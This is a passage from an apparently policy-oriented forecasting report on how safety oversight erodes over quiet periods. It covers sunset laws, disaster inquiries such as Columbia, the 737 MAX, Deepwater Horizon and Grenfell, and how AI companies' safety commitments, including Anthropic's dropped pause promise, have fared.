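Laws can also fail to take effect. Romano (2014), in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, reviewed the Dodd-Frank Act four years after Congress passed it. The Act had told regulators to write 398 rules. They had finished 52%, had not yet proposed 24%, and had missed 45% of the 280 deadlines. According to Coffee, regulators drafted elaborate rules on bankers' incentive pay but had adopted none by 2018, although the requirement was still law.

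Romano blames the delays on a badly designed statute as well as intense lobbying, while Coffee sees them as the start of the usual retreat. Either way, a forecaster would count the delays against survival in effect. Illinois's audit duty doesn't begin until 2028, so it will face the same risk of delay.

The closure figures can also overstate how often an agency's work ends. Lewis counted an agency as ended if it lost its name and location and its functions changed, even when another body took over most of its work. For example, when Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board to carry out the remaining duties. If agencies with successors were counted as surviving, some of Lewis's 251 endings would be survivals. Because the two errors bias the rates in opposite directions and nobody has measured either, the published rates are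 best used to estimate survival in form.

### How an expiry date changes who must act

A sunset provision ends a law or agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters then have to win votes to keep it, instead of opponents having to win votes to remove it.

This makes a large difference when the two sides are evenly matched. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president each have a 50% chance of agreeing to any bill, independently. The bill then has a 12.5% chance of passing. A law with no expiry date therefore has an 87.5% chance of surviving one attempt to repeal it, while a law with an expiry date has only a 12.5% chance of surviving if supporters try once to renew it. Most real renewals have much broader support, but they still have to get through each stage before the deadline.

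In 1976 Colorado became the first state to pass a general sunset law, after a campaign by the citizens' group Common Cause. Romano reports that 35 state legislatures passed such laws in the late 1970s to review agencies that many people thought wasteful. By 1990 enthusiasm had faded because the reviews took so much time and money, although more than 20 states still carried them out in some form.

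State reviews closed some agencies, but no major ones. Colorado's first round abolished a few minor boards, including those that licensed sanitarians and shorthand reporters. Texas, which has one of the most active programmes, has abolished about 40 agencies outright since 1977 and merged or transferred roughly 50 more. Reviews also improved agencies that survived.

Congress considered a general sunset law in the 1970s but didn't pass one. The National Taxpayers Union's *Reform Legislation Would Help Sunset Outdated Federal Programs* backs a 2025 bill that would revive the idea by making every federal agency regularly justify its existence.

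A public body with an expiry date can still last a long time. Among the New Deal bodies that Boin and colleagues studied, the 11 with a sunset clause lasted 22 years on average, compared with 30 for the others. The gap may have little to do with the clause, since there were only 11 cases and the averages don't adjust for other differences between the bodies.

### The argument over reviewing crisis laws

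Romano wants Congress to put an expiry date of five or six years on financial laws passed in a crisis. By then, people should know more about what caused the crisis and what the law has done. She would have each law state in advance how to judge its success. A panel of independent experts would recommend whether to keep, change or repeal it. If the committees in Congress did nothing, the recommendation would go to a vote automatically.

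Coffee objects that the review would take place after the public had lost interest, when the industry's influence was strongest. He also thinks it unnecessary, since regulators and legislators usually correct excessive rules fairly quickly. Romano replies that these objections conflict. If industry controls the regulators, a public review by Congress should be harder for it to control than an agency's internal decisions. If regulators do correct mistakes, a review would speed up the corrections.

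Her reply is persuasive about the quality of a review, but a law that the panel found effective would still expire if Congress failed to renew it. Legislators could get most of the benefit by requiring the review and the vote while leaving the law in force if the vote failed.

### How seven federal laws fared

The following laws all had expiry dates, and most were meant to reduce some danger.

| Law | What happened at its expiry dates | What mainly decided it |
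|---|---|---|
| Federal assault weapons ban (1994) | Expired in September 2004 | Partisanship and organised opposition |
| Independent counsel law (1978) | Renewed in 1983 and 1987; lapsed in 1992; revived in 1994; expired in 1999 | Partisanship, then dislike in both parties |
| Chemical plant security (2006) | Renewed many times; lapsed in July 2023 | One senator's objection, with little pressure to overcome it |
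| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (2015) | Lapsed in October 2025; revived in November; extended in February 2026 to the end of September | A government shutdown and an unrelated dispute about speech |
| Foreign surveillance under Section 702 (2008) | Renewed in 2012, 2018 and 2024, the last time for only two years | Privacy concerns in both parties and anger about other surveillance |
| Pandemic preparedness (2006) | Renewed in 2013 and 2019; many provisions lapsed in September 2023 | A partisan dispute about drug shortages |
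| Terrorism insurance (2002) | Renewed in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019, after a 12-day lapse in early 2015; runs to the end of 2027 | Strong business support; an unrelated provision caused the lapse |

The assault weapons ban prohibited making certain semi-automatic guns and large magazines for civilians. Its ten years were not quiet, since they included the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado, where two students killed 13 people. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to renew the ban as part of another gun bill, then rejected the whole bill. The House never voted on a renewal. Public attention after Columbine was not enough to overcome an organised lobby and a hostile majority.

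The independent counsel law allowed a court to appoint a prosecutor to investigate senior officials. Republicans turned against it after a long investigation of the Reagan administration and let it lapse in 1992. Democrats brought it back in 1994 and came to regret it when an independent counsel, Kenneth Starr, investigated President Clinton. By 1999 few in either party wanted to keep it. Both parties had partly learned from how the law worked, but each changed its mind mainly after its own president became the target. The Justice Department replaced the law with weaker rules for appointing special counsels.

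The lapse of the chemical security programme is the best warning for AI safety. The programme required about 3,200 American sites with dangerous chemicals to guard against terrorists, and no such site suffered a major attack while it was in force. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, and the programme's legal authority expired. The government could no longer require sites to have security plans or check workers' names against the terrorist watchlist. Almost nobody in Congress had decided that the danger was over, but nothing happened afterwards to make the Senate find time for a vote.

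The federal terrorism insurance programme had an equally quiet record. The government promises to share insurers' losses from a major attack and has never had to pay, yet Congress has renewed the programme four times. Insurers, property developers and lenders all lobby for it, and a lapse soon causes them trouble because many building loans require terrorism cover. The programme lapsed at the end of 2014 because one senator objected to a separate measure on licensing insurance agents, and Congress restored it within two weeks. The chemical industry also supported its security programme, so organised support doesn't fully explain the different outcomes. The immediate disruption from a lapse probably mattered more.

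The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks with each other and the government. It lapsed on 1 October 2025, the first day of a government shutdown, even though attacks were frequent and business groups wanted to keep it. Senator Paul had opposed a simple renewal because he wanted new limits on the federal cybersecurity agency's work on online speech. The law that ended the shutdown revived the Act until 30 January 2026. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Congress extended it again in February, but only to the end of September, and that the Obernolte–Trahan draft on AI would also renew it.

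Section 702 lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants. Opponents in both parties object that the agencies also search those messages for information about Americans. In 2024 some Republicans were also angry about the surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser under a different part of the law. To win them over, House leaders cut the renewal from five years to two. Congress renewed Section 702, but its supporters had to start defending it again almost immediately.

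Many of the pandemic provisions expired less than five months after the US COVID-19 emergency officially ended, when the danger was still fresh in legislators' minds. The House committee in charge split over whether to add new powers to prevent drug shortages, and the renewal missed its deadline.

Quiet alone didn't decide any of these cases, though it probably helped to end the chemical plant security program by making a delay seem harmless. Partisanship mattered most for the gun ban and the independent counsel, while unrelated disputes repeatedly interrupted laws that most legislators supported. At least six of the seven laws lapsed at some point, but this isn't a typical failure rate, because laws become well known when they lapse.

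It is best to treat an expiry date as a separate risk on top of the yearly hazard rate. Suppose a law has a 4% chance of ending in any year and also expires once during the five years, with a 20% chance that Congress fails to renew it. Its chance of surviving all five years falls from 82% to 0.82 × 0.8, or about 65%. The 20% is only an example, and a forecaster should raise it if the renewal has to pass as part of a larger bill or if nobody would suffer immediately from a lapse.

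### Money without an authorisation

Some programmes carry on for decades after they have apparently expired. An authorisation often covers a fixed number of years, but Congress can, and often does, keep funding the programme through yearly appropriations after the authorisation runs out.

The Congressional Budget Office estimated that Congress provided about $516 billion in 2024 for activities whose authorisations had expired. The largest is veterans' health care, whose authorisation ran out in 1998, but no Congress would stop paying for it. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates trading in futures and other derivatives, has also outlasted its authorisation. Congress gave it an expiry date when creating it in 1974, and Romano cites it as an agency that survives periodic review. Its last authorisation expired in 2013, and it has operated on yearly appropriations since.

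The chemical security programme could not continue in this way because its legal powers were in the law that expired. Congress could still pay the staff, but they could no longer order a company to do anything. A regulator that compels companies to accept audits would fail in the same way if its legal powers expired. A government body that tests AI models by agreement could outlast its authorisation, because it mainly needs money and the companies' cooperation.

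The Obernolte–Trahan draft would authorise CAISI only for fiscal years 2027 to 2029. If the draft became law and Congress never renewed that authorisation, CAISI could still receive as much money in 2031 as before, or none at all, so a forecaster would need to check its yearly appropriation.

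## Comparing quiet periods in other safety-regulated industries

Official inquiries after disasters can show how oversight weakens inside a body that stays open, which closure rates can't, because investigators can demand budgets, staffing records and internal messages that outsiders rarely see.

Inquiries into the space shuttle Columbia, the Boeing 737 MAX, Silicon Valley Bank, the Deepwater Horizon oil rig and Grenfell Tower in London each looked back over years without a comparable disaster. For each, a forecaster needs to know how long the quiet period lasted, who cut or delegated what, whether anyone gave the quiet as a reason, and whether the inquiry linked those changes to the disaster.

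### How safety margins shrink without a decision to be unsafe

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes organisations as working within three boundaries, beyond which they go bankrupt, overload their staff or have accidents. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and workers avoid overload by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Both are behaving reasonably, but together they move the organisation towards an accident.

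Several layers of protection can hide this drift. If a ship has an alarm, a checklist and an officer on watch, skipping the checklist has no visible effect while the other two work. Rasmussen's main example was the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. People in separate departments had each been trying to save time or money, and none could see how their choices combined.

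Rasmussen thought safety campaigns could counter the drift toward unsafe operation, but only while someone kept them going. He preferred to make the boundary of safe operation visible and let people practise working near it. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduced the drift. The simulation shows that the theory is coherent, but it assumes the pressures Rasmussen described, so it isn't independent evidence for them.

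The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed a different account, which she called the normalisation of deviance, in a 1996 book about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes it as a process in which departures from safety rules become ingrained through production pressure, poor communication and workplace culture.

It usually starts when a part behaves in a way the design doesn't allow. Engineers study the problem and conclude that the system can tolerate it. Nothing bad happens the next time, so they come to expect the fault. When a slightly worse one appears, they compare it with the last fault instead of the original design.

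Rasmussen describes people missing the danger because nobody has the whole picture, whereas Vaughan describes people seeing the warning and officially recording it as acceptable. An organisation can have both problems, as NASA did.

### NASA before Columbia

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986 because hot gas had leaked past rubber seals called O-rings in a booster rocket. Seven astronauts died. Flights resumed in September 1988, and the next 87 missions returned safely. On 1 February 2003 Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing another seven. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch.

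The cuts began early in this quiet period. In 1991, less than three years after flights resumed, NASA set out to save 3% to 5% of the shuttle budget each year. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) attributes this effort to a feeling that NASA had overreacted to Challenger and built a bloated safety programme. The shuttle budget then lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, while NASA's whole budget lost 13%.

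| | Before | 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total shuttle workforce | 30,091 (1993) | 17,462 | −42% |
| NASA's own staff on the shuttle | 3,781 (1993) | 1,718 | −55% |
| Headquarters staff on the shuttle | 120 (1993) | 12 | −90% |
| Government inspection points at the Marshall centre | 49,000 (1990) | 13,700 | −72% |

The White House and Congress kept NASA's budget tight, and NASA's leaders chose to protect the space station at the shuttle's expense. They also transferred much of the shuttle work to a private contractor, United Space Alliance, in 1996. NASA staff who had inspected the work directly then relied more on reviews and statistics.

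People cited the quiet period as a reason to reduce oversight. In 1995, a committee led by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early spaceflight, advised NASA that the shuttle was "a mature and reliable system" and needed considerably less government oversight. The shuttle had flown successfully about 43 times since Challenger. By the rule of three, that record was consistent with losing as many as 7% of flights. NASA's independent safety panel objected at the time that the word "mature" suggested complacency.

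The new safety office also had less power than it seemed to. The commission that investigated Challenger had wanted it to have direct authority and to be independent of the programmes it checked. NASA created the office within months, but safety staff at its field centres still depended on those programmes for money. Government auditors pointed this out in 1990, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the office still had the same problem 13 years later.

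Meanwhile, engineers were getting used to foam hitting the shuttle. The design requirements didn't allow it, but pieces came off the same part of the fuel tank on about 10% of the flights with usable images. After one of the largest strikes, in October 2002, managers gave the problem a lower status than earlier ones. Nobody tested what such a piece would do to the front edge of a wing. Engineers had treated O-ring damage the same way before Challenger, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board explained in a chapter Vaughan wrote.

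The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that budget limits, schedule pressure and reliance on past success had helped cause the shuttle accident, but it didn't blame every cut. An outside review in 1994 had found that the first savings came mostly from greater efficiency. The board also said that the weaknesses in inspection and maintenance were unrelated to the accident, though they might have contributed to a future one. The journalist Graham Warwick reported that the board had no confidence that renewed vigilance alone could keep the shuttle safe for "more than a few years".

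### Aircraft certification before the 737 MAX crashes

Before an airliner can carry passengers, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that its design meets safety rules. The FAA has long delegated part of this work to manufacturers' employees. In 2005 it replaced its older arrangements with a programme that gave companies such as Boeing more authority to act on its behalf.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. The plane had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically if a single sensor indicated that it was too high. Faulty readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

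No crash of a US passenger airline had killed more than one person since February 2009. Supporters of delegation argued mostly that it was efficient, because it let FAA engineers concentrate on the riskiest parts of a design. The airlines' safety record made this argument easier to accept. Congress encouraged further delegation in a law that President Trump signed on 5 October 2018, about three weeks before the first crash.

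By then about 45 FAA staff were overseeing roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who did certification work. Boeing's engineers did most of the work to show that the MAX met the rules, and they didn't tell the FAA critical details, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) adds that the FAA lacked the expertise and staff to supervise Boeing's engineers properly.

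By 2015 the FAA already had 13 enforcement investigations open against Boeing, some of them over the company's failure to fix known problems. The FAA also found that Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the agency had represented Boeing instead. Boeing settled for $12 million and agreed to pay up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. The $12 million was about 0.015% of the more than $80 billion in gross profit that Boeing made from 2010 to 2015.

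The inquiries agreed that oversight was weak but disagreed about how much had gone wrong. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed "grossly insufficient oversight" by an FAA too close to Boeing. It also blamed production pressure, bad engineering assumptions and concealment by Boeing, which JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists among the main causes. The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the process had weaknesses. The OIG's finding is more worrying for a forecaster, because a rule can stop working while it is still in force and everyone is following it.

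Normalisation may have played a part after the first crash. An FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nothing changed. The agency told airlines to remind pilots how to respond, but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a software fix.

Alarm over the crashes led Congress to pass a new certification law in December 2020, but whistleblowers soon told the Senate Commerce Committee that FAA certification offices were still understaffed and that company engineers still faced undue pressure. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died, but federal investigators again blamed both Boeing's manufacturing and the FAA's oversight.

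### The 2018 bank rollback

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required stricter supervision of banks with more than $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised the main threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) keep some of the rules for banks above $100 billion. The Fed loosened its rules in 2019. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. It failed in March 2023, when depositors tried to withdraw most of their money within two days.

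Congress acted after about ten quiet years. Supporters of the change said that banks were much stronger than in 2008 and that mid-sized banks had not caused the crisis. In 2015, Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive had asked Congress to raise the threshold, arguing that banks like his did not threaten the wider financial system.

Walter James's *Ideas, Learning, and Reputation* explains the change by regulators' beliefs as well as lobbying. Starting in 2017, officials who put more weight on growth replaced officials who thought strict rules were necessary for stability. At the same time, voters were paying less attention to banking, and a new president and Congress were more sympathetic to the industry. This is close to the cycle Coffee describes, but James also attributes some of the shift to regulators learning from experience.

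The Fed's review of its own supervision, which Vice Chair Michael Barr published in April 2023, mainly blamed the bank's managers. It also found that the rollback and a change in supervisory culture had weakened oversight. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting. From 2016 to 2022, the banking industry's assets grew 37%, while the Fed's supervisory staff shrank 3%. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks had.

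Barr estimated that the old rules would have required the bank to hold more cash and easily sold assets, and that it would have been about 9% short of that requirement in December 2022. He accepted that stricter rules might not have saved it. Randal Quarles, who had led the Fed's supervision during the rollback, disputed that the changes were to blame. Neither man was neutral, since Quarles had a reputation to defend and Barr favoured tighter rules. Quarles's view gets some support from the Fed's 2022 stress tests for larger banks, which didn't include the sharp rise in interest rates that ruined this bank.

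### Offshore drilling before Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas escaping from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. The previous blowout in US waters to cause a comparable public shock was off Santa Barbara, California, in 1969.

The Minerals Management Service oversaw drilling safety and also collected billions of dollars a year in payments from oil companies. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill concluded in 2011 that the agency had usually put revenue ahead of safety. Its budget reached its lowest point in 1996, as companies were moving into much deeper and more dangerous water. By 2010 it had 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico, or one for every 54, compared with one for every five on the Pacific coast.

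Industry also persuaded the agency to delay a compulsory safety rule. In 1991 the agency proposed requiring every operator to have a plan for managing safety, but companies asked for a voluntary approach and it agreed. It proposed a limited compulsory version in 2009, but didn't finish the rule until after the explosion, 19 years after the original proposal.

Offshore drilling's clean record affected presidential decisions. On 2 April 2010, President Obama defended a plan to open more waters to drilling by saying that "oil rigs today generally don't cause spills". When the Deepwater Horizon blew out 18 days later, company executives were aboard, partly to mark the rig's seven years without an injury serious enough to keep a worker off the job. Such injuries are mostly slips, falls and crushed fingers, so their absence is very weak evidence about the chance of a blowout.

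The commission blamed the explosion on mistakes by BP and two contractors, but it also treated weak regulation as a root cause. As evidence, it cited death rates from 2004 to 2009, in the years before the explosion. Offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the rate of those in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both.

### English building safety before Grenfell

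In June 2017 a kitchen fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. During a recent refurbishment, builders had covered the tower in aluminium panels with a highly flammable plastic core.

The quiet period was short and included plenty of warnings. Government-funded researchers tested a panel similar to Grenfell's in 2001, and it burned so violently that they had to stop the test early. The government neither published the result nor tightened its guidance. In 2009 a fire at Lakanal House, another London tower block, killed six people. The coroner asked the government in 2013 to make its fire safety guidance clearer, and a minister promised a new edition by 2016–17, but it had not appeared when Grenfell burned.

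During those years the government was trying to reduce regulation. From 2011, ministers who wanted a new rule that cost businesses money had to remove another of equal cost. By 2016, they had to remove three times the cost they added. When a group of MPs pressed for faster action on fire safety in 2014, a junior minister replied that he had seen nothing to suggest the matter was urgent.

The public inquiry's final report, from 2024, concluded that deregulation had dominated the department's thinking so much that officials ignored or delayed even matters of life and death. The department had also left a relatively junior official with too much responsibility for the guidance. The government had privatised its building research laboratory in 1997, which made the laboratory more dependent on the manufacturers whose products it tested. The inquiry also criticised dishonest manufacturers, so better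 guidance alone might not have been enough.

Fire services' safety audits of buildings in England also fell by about a third in the six years before the fire. Those audits rarely examined outside walls, so this decline in oversight is weak evidence about the cause.

### Correcting for the choice of disasters

All five cases are included here because a disaster happened, so they are a poor guide to how often oversight weakens. Suppose there are 100 systems of safety oversight, of which 60 weaken during a quiet period and 40 hold. Disaster follows in six of the systems that weakened and one of those that held. Someone who studied only those seven disasters would find that oversight had weakened in 86% of cases, although it weakened in only 60% of all the systems. They would also miss the 54 systems that weakened without a disaster.

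Those numbers are invented, because nobody has collected real ones. But the cases offer some evidence that weaker oversight often does no visible harm. Most banks of Silicon Valley Bank's size survived 2023 under the same looser rules. The FAA delegated more and more certification work during decades when flying became much safer.

Hindsight makes the problem worse, because investigators look hard for cuts and ignored warnings after a disaster and can find some in almost any large organisation. The evidence that a cut caused the disaster is stronger if the inquiry can trace it to the specific failure. This was possible for the missing foam tests but not for the reduced inspections at NASA.

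The cases are therefore most useful to forecasters as a guide to what erosion looks like and how soon it can start. The closure rates for agencies and programmes are a better starting point for estimating how often commitments end.

### Where oversight held

American nuclear power is the best-known case of an industry that stayed careful. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. By the end of the year, electricity companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Teams that include experienced staff from other companies visit each plant about every two years and grade it. The grades are confidential, but chief executives see one another's results, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs.

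Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. INPO could also put pressure on a company. After regulators closed the Peach Bottom plant in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty, INPO told the owner's board that its management was at fault, and the top executives soon left.

The political scientist Joseph Rees called nuclear companies "hostages of each other" in a 1994 book. Another meltdown anywhere could have closed all their plants, so each company had a strong reason to care about the weakest operator. They mostly sold electricity in separate areas, which made sharing information easier. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also backed up INPO. It could shut a plant, had its own inspectors at every site, and covered most of its costs with fees from the industry.

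Even this system had a serious lapse. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. The commission had let the owner postpone the inspection by about six weeks, and its inspector general later found that it did so partly to limit the company's costs. The case would be much better known if anything had escaped from the reactor.

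In a second example, the US Navy submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. Within two months the Navy had started SUBSAFE, a programme to make sure that submarines could resist flooding and recover from it. No submarine certified under SUBSAFE has sunk.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA with the Navy's submarine programmes and found that the people who set the technical requirements for SUBSAFE, the submarine safety programme, were independent of the managers responsible for cost and schedule. Managers had to ask them for any exception. SUBSAFE was also relatively protected from budget pressure. The Navy's separate nuclear reactor programme gave its director a term of at least eight years and recorded the reason for every technical requirement, so newcomers could find out what a rule was for before trying to remove it.

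The Navy also kept reminding its people of past accidents. By 2003 its reactor programme had taught more than 5,000 people about NASA's Challenger disaster. NASA itself had no comparable training based on its own accidents.

But a clean record can hide problems here too. A metallurgist at a foundry that supplied steel castings for Navy submarines falsified strength tests for about 30 years before the company discovered it in 2017.

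Airline operations are a useful third example because the FAA both oversees them and certifies aircraft. After a crash near Buffalo, New York, killed 50 people in February 2009, Congress required airline pilots to have more experience, usually 1,500 flying hours. Regional airlines complained that the rule caused a pilot shortage. Victims' families and pilots' unions defended it, and Congress kept it in 2024, after 15 years in which no US passenger airline crash had killed more than one person. Experts still disagree about how much the 1,500-hour requirement contributed to that safety record.

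Airlines get constant feedback from millions of flights, including reports of near misses. A hidden design flaw gives no such feedback until the aircraft is in service. This may be why the FAA's oversight held up better for routine flying than for aircraft certification. The quiet period ended in January 2025, when an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The FAA had not moved the helicopter route after earlier close calls there.

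### How soon erosion began, and how much AI resembles these cases

NASA began cutting the shuttle budget about five years after Challenger. English ministers began restricting new rules two years after Lakanal House, although the policy was not a response to that fire. The United States loosened its bank rules seven to nine years after Congress passed them. If the alarm of 2026 follows the faster cases, cuts to AI oversight could begin well before the end of 2031, even if their effects take longer to show.

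Staff at AI companies might get used to warning signs faster than NASA's engineers did. The space shuttle flew about six times a year, and engineers took many flights to accept falling foam as normal. AI companies test and release models continually, so their staff could start treating a strange test result as normal within months.

Aircraft certification is the closest match to AI. Like aircraft manufacturers, AI developers run most of their own safety tests, know far more about their products than any official does, and compete to release them first. They also face weaker oversight than Boeing did, because the FAA could refuse to certify a plane, while CAISI tests models only by agreement. CAISI also resembles the old drilling regulator, because its mandate includes both testing the industry's products and defending the industry against foreign regulation.

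AI developers may find it harder to copy the nuclear companies' sense of a shared fate. A disaster caused by one AI model could bring strict rules for every developer, which gives them all a reason to watch the least careful one. But a developer that falls behind while checking its rivals could lose its market, a danger the nuclear companies hardly faced.

In the table, "years" means the time from the named starting point to the disaster, except in the last three rows, where it means how long the safety record lasted. The judgements about AI are rough.

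| Case | Staff or money fell behind | Checks moved to industry | Rules loosened or delayed | Warnings became normal | Years | Resemblance to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA before Columbia | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | 12 from the first cuts | Medium: experimental technology treated as routine, but no commercial rivals |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | 13 from the new delegation programme | High: self-testing, expert developers and a race to market |
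| Silicon Valley Bank | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | 5 from the 2018 law | Medium: fast growth and size thresholds, but examiners had legal powers |
| Deepwater Horizon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | 19 from the first proposed safety rule | Medium to high: technology outran a regulator with mixed aims |
| Grenfell Tower | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 8 from Lakanal House | Low to medium: slow technology and many small firms, but ignored test results |
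| Nuclear plants and INPO | No | Yes, with a strong regulator behind | No | Once, at Davis-Besse | 47 without another meltdown | Medium: few expert operators with a shared fate, but little competition |
| Navy submarines | No | No | No | No, though a supplier faked tests | 63 without losing a certified submarine | Low: one owner and no market pressure |
| US airline operations | No | Partly | No | Late in the period | 16 between major crashes | Low to medium: constant feedback that rare AI disasters don't provide |

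## Forecasting company safety teams, testing budgets and pledges

AI companies have been making formal safety promises since 2023, and by the main count no major AI incident has happened since then. Their record is therefore direct evidence of how such promises fare in quiet years. But it covers only a few companies over about three and a half years, when they were also competing for customers and investors. A forecaster has to estimate how much of the erosion in their promises came from that competition.

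### How many promises the companies kept

In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by seven AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models before release, share information about risks and protect their model weights.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For each of the 16 companies, they looked for evidence the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

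The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven of them scoring zero. They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only Google and Inflection got credit for empowering their trust and safety teams, which mostly deal with misuse of a company's products.

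A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company may protect its weights well and have good reasons to keep the details secret. Some high scores are too generous, because companies that don't generate images or sound still got full marks for labelling them.

The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, some of these promises are easy to keep and should last, but they also changed little. Before forecasting whether a promise will survive, a forecaster should check whether the company ever carried it out.

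### Steady grades and weaker pledges

The study is a snapshot, so it can't show whether companies are getting better or worse. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more useful for that because a new edition appears about every six months. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material and companies' survey answers, with a cut-off of 3 June. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

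In the 2026 AI Safety Index, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the top three scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01 out of 4. Each is within a tenth of a point of the same company's score in December 2025.

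But the July edition found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A company can drop its most demanding promise while its overall grade hardly changes, so forecasters should track individual promises.

The institute is also an advocacy group. It organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. Its president, Max Tegmark, has called legally binding standards "the only solution". At least two of the seven experts also run groups that campaign on AI. These leanings could affect the grades, but they matter less for the finding on pause promises, because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new texts.

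### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Under its if-then policy of September 2023, Anthropic would pause training if a model reached a dangerous capability level before the required safeguards were ready. PC Gamer quoted the policy as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it moved protection against governments stealing model weights into the second group. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including filters for questions about biological weapons. It also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a list of nonbinding safety goals.

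Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- **Unclear test results.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that didn't prove they could help someone make a weapon. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and newer models were available by the time such trials finished.
- **Politics.** Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had gained little ground in Washington.
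- **Cost.** Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

All three relied on an argument about competition. If one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its influence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so the company gave up the promise before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind.

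None of these reasons is evidence that the danger was smaller than Anthropic had thought. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research. A forecaster who separates learning from decay should therefore count the change as decay, even though the company explained it openly.

People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. The 2023 policy already let it loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second version also allowed this if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been able to revise its promises, but was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. One commenter replied that employees had told him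 more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

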